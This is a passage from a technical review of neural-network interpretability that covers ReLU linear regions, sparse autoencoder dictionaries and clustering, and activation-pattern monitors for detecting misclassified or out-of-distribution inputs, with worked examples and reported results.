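Montúfar and colleagues use folds of this kind to prove a lower bound on the maximum number of regions. For L layers of n neurons each and d inputs, where n is at least d, some choice of weights gives at least this many:

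(⌊n/d⌋ᵈ)^(L−1) × [C(n,0) + … + C(n,d)]

The symbol ⌊n/d⌋ means n/d rounded down. With two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons, this is 256² × 529, or about 35 million regions. A single layer with the same 96 neurons has at most 4,657. At any depth, N neurons can make at most 2ᴺ regions, because there are only 2ᴺ possible activation patterns.

These networks use carefully chosen weights. Montúfar and colleagues point out that slightly changing the weights does not destroy the regions, so random weights have some chance, though possibly a very small one, of producing as many.

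### How many regions networks usually have

Hanin and Rolnick studied the average number of regions instead of the maximum. Let N be the total number of neurons in all layers. They prove that in any large enough cube of input space, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most:

(TN)ᵈ/d! when N is at least d
2ᴺ when N is at most d

T is a constant that doesn't depend directly on depth. The theorem requires that:

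- the weights and biases are random and vary continuously, and no two connections share a weight;
- the biases are spread out, so that knowing all the other weights and biases does not pin one down too closely;
- on average, no neuron's pre-activation changes too steeply anywhere in the input space.

T depends on how spread out the biases are and how steep the slopes are. In a network with one input, for example, a region can end only where some neuron's pre-activation crosses zero, so a neuron creates many boundaries only if its pre-activation crosses zero many times. This requires either steep slopes, so that the pre-activation swings over a wide range, or a bias that happens to fall within a narrow band. The folding network uses steep slopes, which double with each layer and reach 1,024 by the tenth.

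Hanin and Rolnick show that the slopes stay moderate for wide networks with standard random starting weights. Training could in principle make them steep, so they also counted regions in trained networks, beginning with classifiers of handwritten digits. They counted the regions on planes through the origin and two training images. On a plane, the formula for a single layer gives about N²/2 regions. Networks of several shapes started with close to this many regions whatever their depth, and the count changed little over 20 passes through the data.

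Hanin and Rolnick then chose tasks for which extra regions should be useful. They trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for random points in a plane. It started with about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. The number rose as the network memorised more points, but only to a small multiple of the starting value, far below the 35 million that a network of this shape can have. Changing the learning rate or the scale of the starting weights made little difference. Gradient descent evidently does not find the folded solutions, even when they would help.

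This is strong evidence that depth adds few regions in practice, at least in small, fully connected networks. (The theorem excludes convolutional networks because they reuse weights. Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result for them but have not checked the details.) However, the number of regions can still be large, because d is an exponent in the bound. The experiments counted regions only along lines and planes, where d is effectively 1 or 2.

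The digit classifiers have 784 inputs. In one with three layers of 32 neurons, a line through the input space crosses roughly 96 regions. But 32 boundaries in general position in 784 dimensions produce every possible pattern, so the first layer alone makes 2³², or 4.3 billion, regions. For the whole network, the theorem's bound is 2⁹⁶, which is the number of possible patterns. In Hanin and Rolnick's title, "surprisingly few" means few compared with what depth could achieve. The 10^749 regions in the GPT-2 example come from a single layer, so their result doesn't reduce that number.

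### The regions that data reach

Nearly all of these regions are irrelevant in practice, because a dataset of a million inputs can reach at most a million of them. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that relies on this to convert a trained network into a list of linear models, one for each region that contains training data. Its intended uses include assessing the credit risk of home loans, where a bank needs to explain its model.

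Almost every input may have a region to itself. Sudjianto and colleagues call regions with a single training example or examples of only one class a "critical issue" for networks with more parameters than they need. When a region contains only one example, its map is still exactly what the network computes there, but the data contain no second example to check an interpretation against.

He and colleagues found the same problem in nearly all of their image classifiers, the main exceptions being very narrow networks. In the narrowest of their digit classifiers with one hidden layer, nearly all images shared regions, and this sharing almost disappeared as width increased. But the activation patterns of these narrowest networks also predicted the digit poorly, so making a network narrow enough for its images to share regions made the patterns much less informative.

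Describing a network region by region can easily take more numbers than the network has weights. A digit classifier with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons, ten outputs and no biases has 79,400 weights. Each region's matrix has 7,840 entries, so if each of the 60,000 training images has its own region, writing out all the matrices takes about 470 million numbers, nearly 6,000 times the number of weights.

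The matrices repeat much of the same information because, in a network like this one, each is a sum of fixed contributions from the neurons that are on. Finkel and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the whole collection has only neurons × (inputs + outputs − 1) degrees of freedom, or 79,300 here. So all the maps can be described briefly, but doing so amounts to describing the individual neurons. That removes the reason for using regions as the units, unless regions provide shorter descriptions of meaning.

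### Accuracy against length

In 2024 Sharkey judged regions by a trade-off between the accuracy of a description and its length. A list of a network's weights is perfectly accurate, but it is very long and explains nothing. A good method should break the network into few parts that capture most of what it does, and each part should take only a few words to explain.

On this test, Sharkey rejected the unit that he and his colleagues had proposed two years earlier. He granted that regions are in some sense more faithful than directions to a network's nonlinear structure, but found that there are far too many of them. Clustering them had not solved the problem, because clusters do not break into parts that can be recombined, though he left open whether a better way of grouping regions might solve it. He thought SAEs did better, since they are trained for both accuracy and sparsity.

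One reader doubted that SAEs give shorter descriptions in any meaningful sense. An SAE uses few dictionary entries for each input, but the dictionary is large and the reconstruction is imperfect. For example, each dictionary that Korznikov and colleagues trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 directions of 2,304 numbers. That is about 170 million numbers, roughly twice the number of weights in an average layer of that model. The reader added that anyone willing to lose some accuracy could get a shorter description by training a smaller network.

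Sharkey replied that we need to describe the network together with its data. If a network uses superposition, it can perform different computations on different inputs, and we can't tell from the weights alone which computations it performs on which inputs. A description of what happens on every input would be much longer than the weights, so a large dictionary could still shorten it. Using a smaller network would not help, because one that performed as well would presumably pack the same computations more tightly, leaving just as much to explain.

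The problem with describing a network by its regions is that the list of meanings grows with the data. Suppose that each input has or lacks each of 20 features. A dictionary needs only 20 labels to describe all 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. If every combination has its own region, a list of regions needs about a million labels, and an unfamiliar combination needs a new one. Recording the patterns themselves is manageable, since each input's pattern has only 3,072 digits.

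But the reply does not establish that SAEs pass the test. The reader answered that the argument depends on what counts as a part, when a part is active and how a description may be compressed, none of which has an agreed definition. Sharkey agreed that a more formal account was needed but said he was not well placed to supply one. The example of 20 labels also assumes that each feature keeps its meaning in every combination, which Black and colleagues had questioned because different combinations interfere differently. The case against regions is therefore stronger than the case for SAEs, since an unshared region cannot help describe a new input, while a dictionary entry only might.

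Another reader doubted that any complete description could be short. For a ten-terabyte model, this reader expected a manual of about the same size, or perhaps a hundredth of that if the manual could rely on concepts people already have. Sharkey agreed that a manual of the model's size seemed reasonable, but he suggested that AI systems could do most of the work and that many uses would not need the whole manual. Checking a model for deception, for example, might require understanding only a tiny fraction of the network.

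### Ways to reduce the number

Black and colleagues addressed this by merging regions whose patterns are a small Hamming distance apart, but merging does not make the full set of regions manageable. Suppose each group in the GPT-2 example contains every pattern that differs from a central one in at most 307 of the 3,072 digits (about a tenth). A group then holds at most about 10^432 patterns, so covering all the regions would still take more than 10^316 groups.

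Merging is more promising when limited to the patterns that data produce. The nearest-neighbour tests by Göring and colleagues show that images with similar patterns usually have the same class. But their classifier compares each new image with the stored pattern of every training image, so the list of patterns grows with the dataset. If only class matters, ten groups might be enough. Finer meanings need more groups, and the number depends on how different two patterns can be before their meanings differ.

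Sudjianto and colleagues merge connected regions whose linear models have similar coefficients, and attach regions with one example or one class to the nearest region that has plenty of data. Comparing coefficients takes into account what the network does in each region, whereas Hamming distance counts every digit of the activation pattern equally. But coefficients are easiest to compare when each input has a clear meaning, such as a borrower's income, and the entries of a hidden layer's vector usually have no such meaning. The merged model is also only an approximation of the original network.

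Researchers can also compute patterns over fewer layers, which leaves fewer boundaries. Göring and colleagues needed only the last hidden layer to match the accuracy of wide, deep classifiers. But in the GPT-2 example, even a single layer can have 10^749 regions. The late layers of a classifier may use far fewer patterns in practice, but they reveal little about how the classifier reached its answer.

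The remaining option is to ignore some neurons. Kumar and colleagues found in 2019 that many neurons in trained networks are either on for every training example or off for every training example. Dropping these neurons shortens the patterns but doesn't merge any regions that the training data reach, because a neuron that never switches can't distinguish two training examples. To reduce the number of regions in use, researchers have to drop neurons that do switch. Twenty neurons can produce about a million patterns, so to guarantee no more than about a million groups, researchers could keep only 20 of the 3,072 neurons.

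The error from ignoring a neuron's digit depends on the neuron's weights. In the three-neuron network, ignoring the third digit merges regions 110 and 111. Using the first region's map for both gives an output of 1.7 at (0.9, 0.8), where the correct output is 0.3. If the third neuron's outgoing weight were −0.01 instead of −2, the error would be only 0.007, and a researcher could safely ignore that digit near this input.

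## Whether regions can be split into reusable parts

Sharkey and some of his co-authors moved from regions to sparse dictionaries, and the objection that seems to have influenced them most is that clusters do not split into reusable parts, such as one for ducks and one for sunshine.

### Clustering as a one-item dictionary

Barez and colleagues write the approximation of an activation vector as Dz, where D is a dictionary and z is a sparse list of strengths. Clustering fits this formula if exactly one entry of z can be nonzero. The columns of D are then the cluster centres, and z only indicates which cluster the input is in. Black and colleagues made this comparison themselves in 2022 and conceded that it would be better to let several entries be nonzero at once.

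A dictionary still needs far fewer labels than clusters do, even if few features are present at once. With five of 20 features present at a time, clusters need a label for each of the C(20,5) = 15,504 combinations, while a dictionary needs one for each of the 20 features.

Clusters of activation patterns are easier to interpret when each input can belong to only one case. *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network* (2021) trained a small network on a logical formula in which one variable determined which of two others the answer depended on. The activation patterns formed three clusters, one for the inputs for which the network answered "false" and one for each of the two ways of getting "true".

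When Sharkey left room in 2024 for a better way of grouping regions, he had in mind methods that are "more compositional than clustering".

### Why patterns do not simply add up

Black and colleagues answer the composition objection with their earlier point that a dictionary alone does not show which neurons a new combination of features will turn on. If each combination interacts with the neurons' thresholds in its own way, it behaves like a separate feature, and giving it its own label is less wasteful than it looks.

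In the three-neuron network, the patterns for (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6) are 100 and 010, but the pattern for the combined input (0.6, 0.6) is 111, not 110. Combining features can also turn a neuron off if one of them has a negative weight.

Black and colleagues expected these interactions to have some statistical and geometric structure, and suggested learning a dictionary over the activation patterns instead of clustering them. In the example, such a dictionary could have one part for each input and a third part, 001, for the two inputs together. If all the interactions involved pairs, a dictionary for 20 features would need 20 parts for the single features and 190 for the pairs, and these 210 parts might cover all 15,504 combinations. The number of parts needed would grow quickly if many neurons responded only to particular groups of three, four or five features.

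Sharkey (2023) argued in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* that explaining a ReLU layer by its activation pattern is circular. The pattern determines which features the layer outputs, but in Sharkey's view the only general way to find the pattern is to run the layer.

This seems too pessimistic for a single layer, where a dictionary and the layer's weights together predict the pattern if the dictionary reconstructs the input accurately enough. A neuron's pre-activation is the sum of the features' contributions and a bias, and its sign gives the digit. For the third neuron, the contributions are 0.6 and 0.6 and the bias is −1, so the total is 0.2 and the neuron is on. But this prediction is a long calculation rather than a short explanation, because each of thousands of digits can depend on every feature present. In deeper layers, the contributions also depend on digits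 from earlier layers.

Sharkey's alternative was to change the network. A bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums of the input, with ⊙ standing for entry-by-entry multiplication:

(W₁x) ⊙ (W₂x)

If a neuron squares a weighted sum of features, its output is a sum of terms that each involve one pair of features, or one feature paired with itself. For example, a neuron that computes (x₁ + x₂)² outputs 0.36 for the input (0.6, 0) and 0.36 for (0, 0.6). For (0.6, 0.6) it outputs 1.44, of which 0.72 comes from the interaction term, 2x₁x₂. That term stays the same whatever other features are present, so a researcher could work it out once and reuse it.

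Sharkey cites earlier experiments in which language models of about 120 million parameters did at least as well with bilinear layers as with ReLU or GELU layers of the same size, and only slightly worse than with SwiGLU. But the method doesn't help with existing models trained with thresholds.

### Sparse autoencoders have regions too

The two sides of the dispute are closer mathematically than they look. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has its own threshold or ranking step. As long as the same dictionary entries are active, the SAE is an affine map, and the inputs that activate those entries form a convex region. A TopK SAE with 20 entries, five active at a time, has up to 15,504 regions. This matches the number of clusters in the earlier example, but each region's map uses five of the same 20 directions.

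These regions belong to the SAE, not the model it describes. Their boundaries are where a dictionary entry starts or stops contributing to the reconstruction, and the model's own neurons may not switch there. The result therefore does not support the claim that the model's regions are meaningful.

For TopK SAEs, Budd and colleagues also worked out the exact arrangement of the regions. It is a variant of the Voronoi diagram, which divides a space among a set of centres by assigning each point to the nearest one. A *power diagram* adds a weight αᵢ to each centre μᵢ, and assigns a point x to the centre with the smallest value of:

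‖x − μᵢ‖² − αᵢ

A larger weight gives a centre a larger cell. In a *K-th order* power diagram, each cell contains the points that have the same K centres with the lowest values. Budd and colleagues prove that the regions of a TopK SAE always form a K-th order power diagram, and that every such diagram corresponds to some TopK SAE. The centres are the rows of the encoder's weight matrix, and each weight is αᵢ = 2bᵢ + ‖μᵢ‖², where bᵢ is the entry's bias. Substituting this into the expression above gives:

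‖x‖² − 2(μᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The first term is the same for every centre, so the K lowest values belong to the entries with the K highest pre-activations, which are the ones TopK keeps.

The dictionary of three directions 120 degrees apart, used earlier to explain SAEs, is a small example. With no biases and one active entry, the plane splits into three equal wedges that meet at the origin, each centred on one of the directions. With two active entries, there are still three wedges, but each corresponds to a pair of directions and lies between them. With one active entry again, raising the first entry's bias to 0.3 moves the meeting point from the origin to (−0.2, 0), which enlarges the first wedge and shrinks the other two.

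Sharing a dictionary limits where the regions can go. In a K-th order diagram, the centre of each cell is the average of K encoder rows. With four entries in a plane, two of them active at a time, there are six possible cells. Choosing six centres independently would mean setting 12 coordinates, but the four encoder rows have only eight, so a researcher usually can't put all six regions exactly where they want them.

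### Local directions or shared ones

Budd and colleagues then asked which description would be most accurate if each region could have its own map. They measured accuracy by the squared reconstruction error and added a penalty, λ, for every nonzero strength. In the best solution, each region has a centre, the average of its data, and its own directions, those along which its data vary most. The solution includes a direction only if the variance along it is greater than λ. For example, if a region's variances are 4, 1 and 0.1 and λ is 0.5, the solution includes the first two directions.

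An SAE usually can't match this because all regions have to share its directions. When Budd and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on 100 points from three clusters in a plane, the SAEs were more accurate than replacing each point with its cluster's centre, but less accurate than using the centre plus one local direction for each cluster.

The extra accuracy means that the strengths no longer have a shared meaning across regions. The clouds that Shafran and colleagues fitted to language models are close to this kind of description. In the cloud for film genres, the first direction promotes words such as "fantasy" and "tale", while in the cloud for the word "National", the first direction promotes "Register" and "Historic". A strength of 2 on direction 1 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which cloud it refers to.

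Suppose that a model recognises 100 animals and ten conditions, such as sunshine or snow, which can each be present or absent. The number of labels then depends heavily on the method:

| Description | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| One cluster for each combination | 102,400 |
| One region for each animal, with ten local directions | 1,100 |
| One shared dictionary | 110 |

Local directions avoid most of the repeated labelling that clustering requires, because conditions such as sunshine can combine freely within the region for one animal, such as ducks. But a researcher still has to label sunshine separately for each of the 100 animals.

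Whether this repetition is worthwhile depends on the model. If sunshine has the same direction and effects for every animal, local descriptions repeat one fact 100 times. If its direction or effects vary, a shared entry for sunshine is inaccurate for at least some animals. Budd and colleagues describe shared SAE codes as monosemantic, but sharing an entry makes it possible, not certain, that the entry has one meaning everywhere. Black and colleagues' original complaint was that directions often have different meanings in different places.

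Shafran and colleagues found some evidence for local descriptions. They broke 50 activation vectors into parts using their clouds and using SAEs, then measured what share of the parts, weighted by length, was interpretable. The average was 96% for clouds and 29% for SAEs, but these figures aren't fully comparable. For SAEs, a language model judged whether an entry's published description fitted the text. For a vector's position within a cloud, graduate students judged whether its nearest neighbours shared a concept that distant points lacked. The cloud method also has only two parts to interpret for each vector.

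A more informative experiment tested whether the centres or the local directions held the information. In Gemma-2-2B, the centres alone were enough to locate the model's representation of an entity's continent, and the score was 86 with or without the local directions. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, the score fell from 80 to 39 without the local directions. Some information therefore depends on which region a vector is in, and some on where it lies inside the region.

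Neighbouring clouds often shared a theme. Of 670 clouds, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. A researcher would have to combine such clouds to cover the whole theme, which brings back the problem of deciding where a group of regions ends.

### The shapes that one entry can find

Entries in a shared dictionary can pick out different kinds of region. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) compared several types of SAE by the set of inputs that turn on a single entry.

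In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, the inputs that activate an entry form a half-space, so one entry can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. In a TopK SAE, whether an entry is active also depends on how strongly the input activates other entries, and the inputs that activate it form a set of pyramid-like pieces. An entry can therefore isolate concepts that differ in direction even when no flat boundary would work. But TopK uses the same number of entries for every input, which suits concepts that all vary in the same number of dimensions.

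A half-space also has no outer limit, so once an input has crossed the boundary, moving further in the same direction never turns the entry off. A single ReLU entry therefore cannot specify the range of sizes over which a direction keeps its meaning, as Black and colleagues wanted a unit to do.

Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE, which replaces the encoder's weighted sums with squared distances to a set of learned points, or prototypes. It then converts these distances into strengths that are never negative and add up to 1. If the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.2, 0.6 and 3, and the scaling factor is 1, the strengths are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. If the squared distances are instead 0.1, 2 and 3, the strengths are 1, 0 and 0. SpaDE therefore treats an input near one prototype much as clustering would, and represents an input between prototypes as a mixture.

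They tested the SAEs on artificial clusters in a plane and used F1 to score how well the best entry matched each cluster. F1 is 1 when an entry is active for all of the cluster's points and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate from the others, but at most 0.5 on one that a flat boundary could not. SpaDE scored 1 on both. In another test, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of the variation in a cluster only when it had more active entries than the cluster had dimensions.

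SpaDE also had the most specific entries on a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, where the concepts were parts of speech, and on the image model DINOv2. But in all these experiments each input belonged to only one concept, which is when clustering works well, so the results do not show that SpaDE can handle several features at once. The strengths it assigns to its entries must add up to 1, so each of two independent features may look weaker when the other is present. Hindupur and colleagues also warn that its entries can become too specialised, and in one experiment SpaDE split a single cluster in two.

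### Building a concept from several entries

Another way to make regions more flexible is to combine several entries. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* defines a unit as the set of inputs that turn on every entry in a chosen group, and proves when such a unit can separate a concept from other inputs in a ReLU SAE. Essentially, it can if no other input lies inside the concept's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all its examples. The proof shows that suitable entries could exist, but not that training will find them.

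In an experiment with artificial data, one cluster was surrounded by others. The best single ReLU entry had an F1 score of 0.405, while seven entries together had a score of 0.887. Each entry excluded a different neighbour. An entry that looks polysemantic on its own can therefore form one side of a region that has a clear meaning.

The gains on real data varied. For photographs of tench, five ReLU entries raised the score from 0.446 to 0.768. For sentences from one-star reviews, three ReLU entries raised the score only from 0.541 to 0.590. Across both kinds of SAE, 12 of 15 concepts got their best score from a single TopK entry, whose region already depends on competing entries.

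The same paper tested whether combinations of entries have meanings of their own in Gemma-2-2B. A rule gave a good description of 31% of overlaps (the inputs that activated both entries in a pair), but of only 1–4% of the sets of inputs that activated one entry and not the other. One overlap, between an entry for forms of "add" and another for verbs related to sorting, contained "add", "insert" and "delete". Other overlaps had no apparent meaning, even when the two entries fired together far more often than expected by chance.

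These overlaps are encouraging for composition, but they did not closely follow human categories. In the paper, the smallest entry active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with a given letter roughly matched that set of tokens in only 5% of cases. The entry for "b", for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox".

Reusable parts alone don't make regions interpretable. A ReLU layer's regions are already intersections of half-spaces, one for each neuron, and the same neuron helps define a huge number of regions. But many neurons have no clear meaning. An SAE replaces their half-spaces with others that researchers hope will be easier to label.

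### Dictionaries with on/off entries

The experiments on image classifiers suggested that the on/off pattern carries most of the information. If so, a dictionary might not need activation strengths. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) tested dictionaries in which every entry is either 0 or 1. Quirke and colleagues were concerned that many SAE entries are interpretable only when strongly active, and that strengths might contain information that nobody can interpret.

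The method selects the top dictionary entries and sets each positive one to 1. Inputs with the same active entries therefore get the same reconstruction, as in clustering, but the reconstruction is a sum of shared parts. With five of 20 entries active, the method can produce up to 15,504 different vectors from 20 directions. This is close to a compositional form of clustering, although it groups inputs by which dictionary entries are active, not by which of the model's neurons are active.

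Quirke and colleagues trained both binary and ordinary dictionaries on SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. Most of their tests used transcoders with an extra linear path from input to output. They scored 400 entries with the same kind of automated test that Heap and colleagues used, and Llama 3.1 wrote and applied the explanations. Binary entries scored at least as well as ordinary ones in every layer tested. However, replacing part of the model with a binary dictionary damaged its predictions more than replacing it with an ordinary one.

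Weighting each entry's score by how often it fired removed the advantage and left the ordinary dictionaries slightly more interpretable overall. One binary transcoder had an uninterpretable entry that was active on more than half of all tokens, while no entry in the ordinary one was active on more than 10%. A few such entries can lower the weighted average a lot. For example, if 99 entries each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and one fires on 50% and scores 0.5, the plain average is 0.90 but the weighted average is 0.57.

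In a single run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, however, the binary dictionary did better even after weighting, scoring 0.80 against 0.66. After some further training on the 135-million-parameter model, binary dictionaries were also better at using a few entries to pick out labelled concepts in three of four layers. But automatic scores can be too high. One entry had a perfect score for an explanation that linked it to the verb "search", yet it did not fire on some uses of that word. The test missed this because it drew its inactive examples at random.

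Quirke and colleagues do not recommend binary dictionaries for most purposes. They suspect that removing the strengths pushes uninterpretable information into frequently active entries, and that some polysemanticity may be impossible to remove. A narrower explanation is that some quantities are continuous. One on/off entry can record that a text is emotional, but it takes several to record how emotional it is. Quirke and colleagues suggest trying dictionaries with both on/off and continuous entries.

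### Factorising the patterns themselves

Black and colleagues proposed learning a dictionary over the on/off states of a model's own neurons. None of these methods does that, and nobody appears to have published a direct attempt, though some work comes close.

The neuron groups in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* are one example of reusable parts. Several groups can be active at once, and their sum rebuilds an input's activations, so the description is compositional, unlike clustering. Multiplying a group by the layer's output weights gives the direction it adds to the residual stream. But the groups depend on how strongly neurons fire, so they don't show whether the on/off states alone would split into similar parts.

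*Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability* (2019) uses the on/off states more directly, by separating the neurons that are on for an image from those that are off and finding the main patterns of sensitivity in each group. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the patterns from the neurons that were off showed fine details of the image, since something in the image has to turn those neurons off. But the method finds patterns separately for each image, so a pattern from one image may not recur in another.

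An inactive neuron sometimes indicates that a feature is present and is holding the neuron below its threshold. A dictionary that describes each pattern only as a combination of active neurons would treat that zero as the absence of a feature.

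## Activation patterns as signals of unusual inputs

A researcher can use an activation pattern without knowing what any of its digits mean. A runtime monitor compares each new input's pattern with those that the training data produced, and warns if the new pattern is unlike all of them. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) proposed such a monitor for safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars. A classifier has to choose one of its classes even for an object that belongs to none of them. In the paper's example, a network labels a scooter as a car, and the monitor warns that no car in the training data produced a similar pattern.

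### Storing the familiar patterns

The monitor works in four steps:

1. Choose a layer close to the output and run the training images through the finished network again.
2. For each class, store the layer's pattern for every training image that the network classified correctly.
3. Add all patterns within a chosen Hamming distance, γ, of a stored one. The enlarged set is the class's "comfort zone".
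4. When the network classifies a new image, look for its pattern in the comfort zone of the predicted class, and raise a warning if it is missing.

Suppose γ is 1, the layer has six neurons, and three training images of stop signs produced the patterns 110010, 110011 and 100010. The network labels two new images as stop signs. The first has the pattern 110110, which differs from 110010 in one digit, so it passes. The second has the pattern 011101. Its nearest stored pattern, 110011, differs from it in four digits, so the monitor raises a warning.

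A larger γ widens the comfort zone, so the monitor flags fewer inputs. Six neurons allow 64 patterns, and the comfort zone contains 3 of them when γ is 0, 16 when it is 1, 38 when it is 2 and 56 when it is 3. At 0 the monitor would flag many ordinary stop signs, and at 3 it would flag almost nothing. Cheng and colleagues suggest raising γ step by step on a separate set of labelled images until a warning is reasonably likely to mean that the network has made a mistake.

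Comfort zones are too large to store as lists. With 40 neurons, each pattern has 820 others within a distance of 2, so 6,000 training images could require nearly five million entries. Cheng and colleagues use binary decision diagrams instead. A binary decision diagram is a chart of yes/no questions, each about one neuron, that merges repeated parts and skips questions that don't affect the result. For example, 110010 and 110011 are both in the set, so the diagram skips the sixth neuron after 11001. Checking an image takes at most one question per neuron, however many patterns the diagram contains.

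The set is also easy to enlarge in this form. To add the patterns at distance 1 from 001, the algorithm ignores each digit in turn, which gives –01, 0–1 and 00–, where a dash stands for either value. In practice, the diagrams can handle only about 200 neurons. For larger layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons that most affect the class score.

### What a warning is worth

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on handwritten digits from MNIST and on German traffic signs. For the traffic signs, they built a comfort zone only for the stop sign and monitored a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons.

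| Images | γ | Share flagged | Share of flagged images that were misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.7% | 10.7% |
| | 1 | 2.0% | 21.9% |
| | 2 | 0.6% | 31.7% |
| Stop signs | 0 | 32.9% | 10.1% |
| | 1 | 15.0% | 19.4% |
| | 2 | 7.1% | 41.2% |
| | 3 | 4.6% | 54.5% |

The digit network misclassified 1.19% of images overall. When γ was 2, a flagged digit was about 27 times as likely to be misclassified as an average one.

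The absence of a warning is much less informative. On 10,000 digits, these percentages correspond to 119 errors. With γ at 0, the monitor flags 82 of them, along with 684 correctly classified digits. With γ at 2, it flags only 41 correctly classified digits but catches only 19 errors. The error rate among the digits that pass is then 1.01%, compared with 1.19% overall, so a user who trusts only those digits gains very little.

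The results for stop signs look better but may be based on very few images. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 240 images, in which case the best result, 54.5%, would be six errors among 11 flagged images.

Cheng and colleagues stress that every warning means the pattern is outside the comfort zone, so it is never a statistical guess. They expect this to make the monitor easier to certify for use in vehicles. But the guarantee is only that the pattern is new, and most of the flagged digits were classified correctly.

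### Binary patterns against other detectors

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) distinguishes between two tasks for a monitor. The first is catching misclassified inputs, whether or not they are unusual. The second is out-of-distribution detection, or catching inputs that do not resemble the training data. The digit and stop-sign results concern the first task, but the scooter example is closer to the second.

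*Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns* (Olber, Radlak and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector that scores an image by the Hamming distance from its activation pattern to the nearest training pattern, much as nearest-neighbour classifiers use such patterns to predict an image's class. The detector stores every training pattern and compares patterns on a graphics processor, which avoids the size limit of decision diagrams.

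Convolutional layers need an extra step because they have so many outputs. A layer with 512 channels and 28 × 28 positions has 401,408. The detector keeps only the highest value in each channel, then sets that channel's digit to 1 if the value is above a chosen percentile. This makes the patterns short enough to compare quickly, but each digit records whether a channel was strongly active rather than whether a neuron was on. Two images in the same region can therefore have different patterns, so the detector's success is only indirect evidence about regions.

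Olber and colleagues ran 308 experiments, each with one set of familiar images, one set of unfamiliar images for tuning the detector, and another set of unfamiliar images for testing it. This is a stricter test than tuning and testing on the same kind of unfamiliar image. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one.

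With the network VGG-16, the pattern detector scored 91.4% on average. The next best method, which measures how far an image's activations are from the average for the nearest class, scored 88.4%. With ResNet-50, the pattern detector was practically tied with an older method called ODIN, at 85.7% against 85.6%. Scores varied widely between datasets. When VGG-16 was trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the pattern detector scored 83.6% and ODIN 91.5%. The pattern detector took 8 milliseconds per image with VGG-16, compared with 217 for the method based on class averages.

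Nobody appears to have compared this detector directly with the leading methods of 2025 and 2026. Several strong recent detectors use the strength of activations as well as, or instead of, their on/off states:

- Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, combine each neuron's output with its influence on the network's decision. Their detector outperformed 21 earlier ones on three standard benchmarks.
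- *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reshapes activation values with a piecewise linear function. It was the only one of 21 methods to rank in the top three on every dataset and architecture tested.
- *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) splits an activation vector into a part that matters for the decision and a part that does not, and reports better averages than other distance-based methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

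*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) still uses activation patterns, applying Hamming distance to group inputs that activate nearly the same neurons. But binary patterns are no longer an obvious first choice among the many methods available. The software library *Monitizer* (2024) offers 19 monitors, 9 datasets and 15 networks.

Activation strengths should help because regions can extend outwards without limit, so an extremely unusual input can still have a familiar pattern. In the three-neuron network from earlier sections, (0.9, 0.8) and (90, 80) both have the pattern 111. If all the training data lay between 0 and 1, a pattern monitor would accept the second point. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) also describes monitors that record the lowest and highest value each neuron reached in training.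 Such a monitor would flag (90, 80).

### Partial patterns as specifications

A monitor can show that a pattern is familiar, but not that the network will always give inputs with that pattern the same label. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022), Geng, Le and colleagues set out to prove that a network gives the same label to every input matching a pattern in which only some of the digits are fixed.

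In the stop-sign example, all three training patterns have the first and fifth neurons on and the third and fourth off, while the other two neurons vary. The partial pattern is therefore 1\*001\*, where an asterisk allows either value. It matches the three training patterns and one new pattern, 100011. A partial pattern covers a union of regions, and this union need not be convex. In the four-neuron network from earlier sections, \*\*\*1 describes the bent strip where the fourth neuron is on.

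With real data, few neurons behave identically for every image of a class, so Geng and colleagues use a cut-off, δ. With δ at 0.99, they fix a neuron as on if it is on for at least 99% of the class's training images, and as off if it is off for at least 99%. Lowering δ fixes more neurons, so fewer images match. For a digit classifier with four layers of 256 neurons, 99% of the test images of the digit 1 matched that digit's partial pattern when δ was 1. This fell to 84% at a δ of 0.99 and 40% at 0.95.

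Geng and colleagues then used Marabou, a program that proves statements about neural networks or finds counterexamples. Such proofs are difficult mostly because some neurons could be either on or off, and the program may have to consider both cases. A partial pattern specifies in advance whether many of these neurons are on or off, which leaves fewer cases to consider.

With δ at 0.99, Marabou proved that every possible input matching the partial pattern for 1 gets the label 1, including inputs that look nothing like training images. The pattern matches 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1. The partial patterns for all ten digits together match 78% of the test images, but the proof for the whole input space is for the digit 1.

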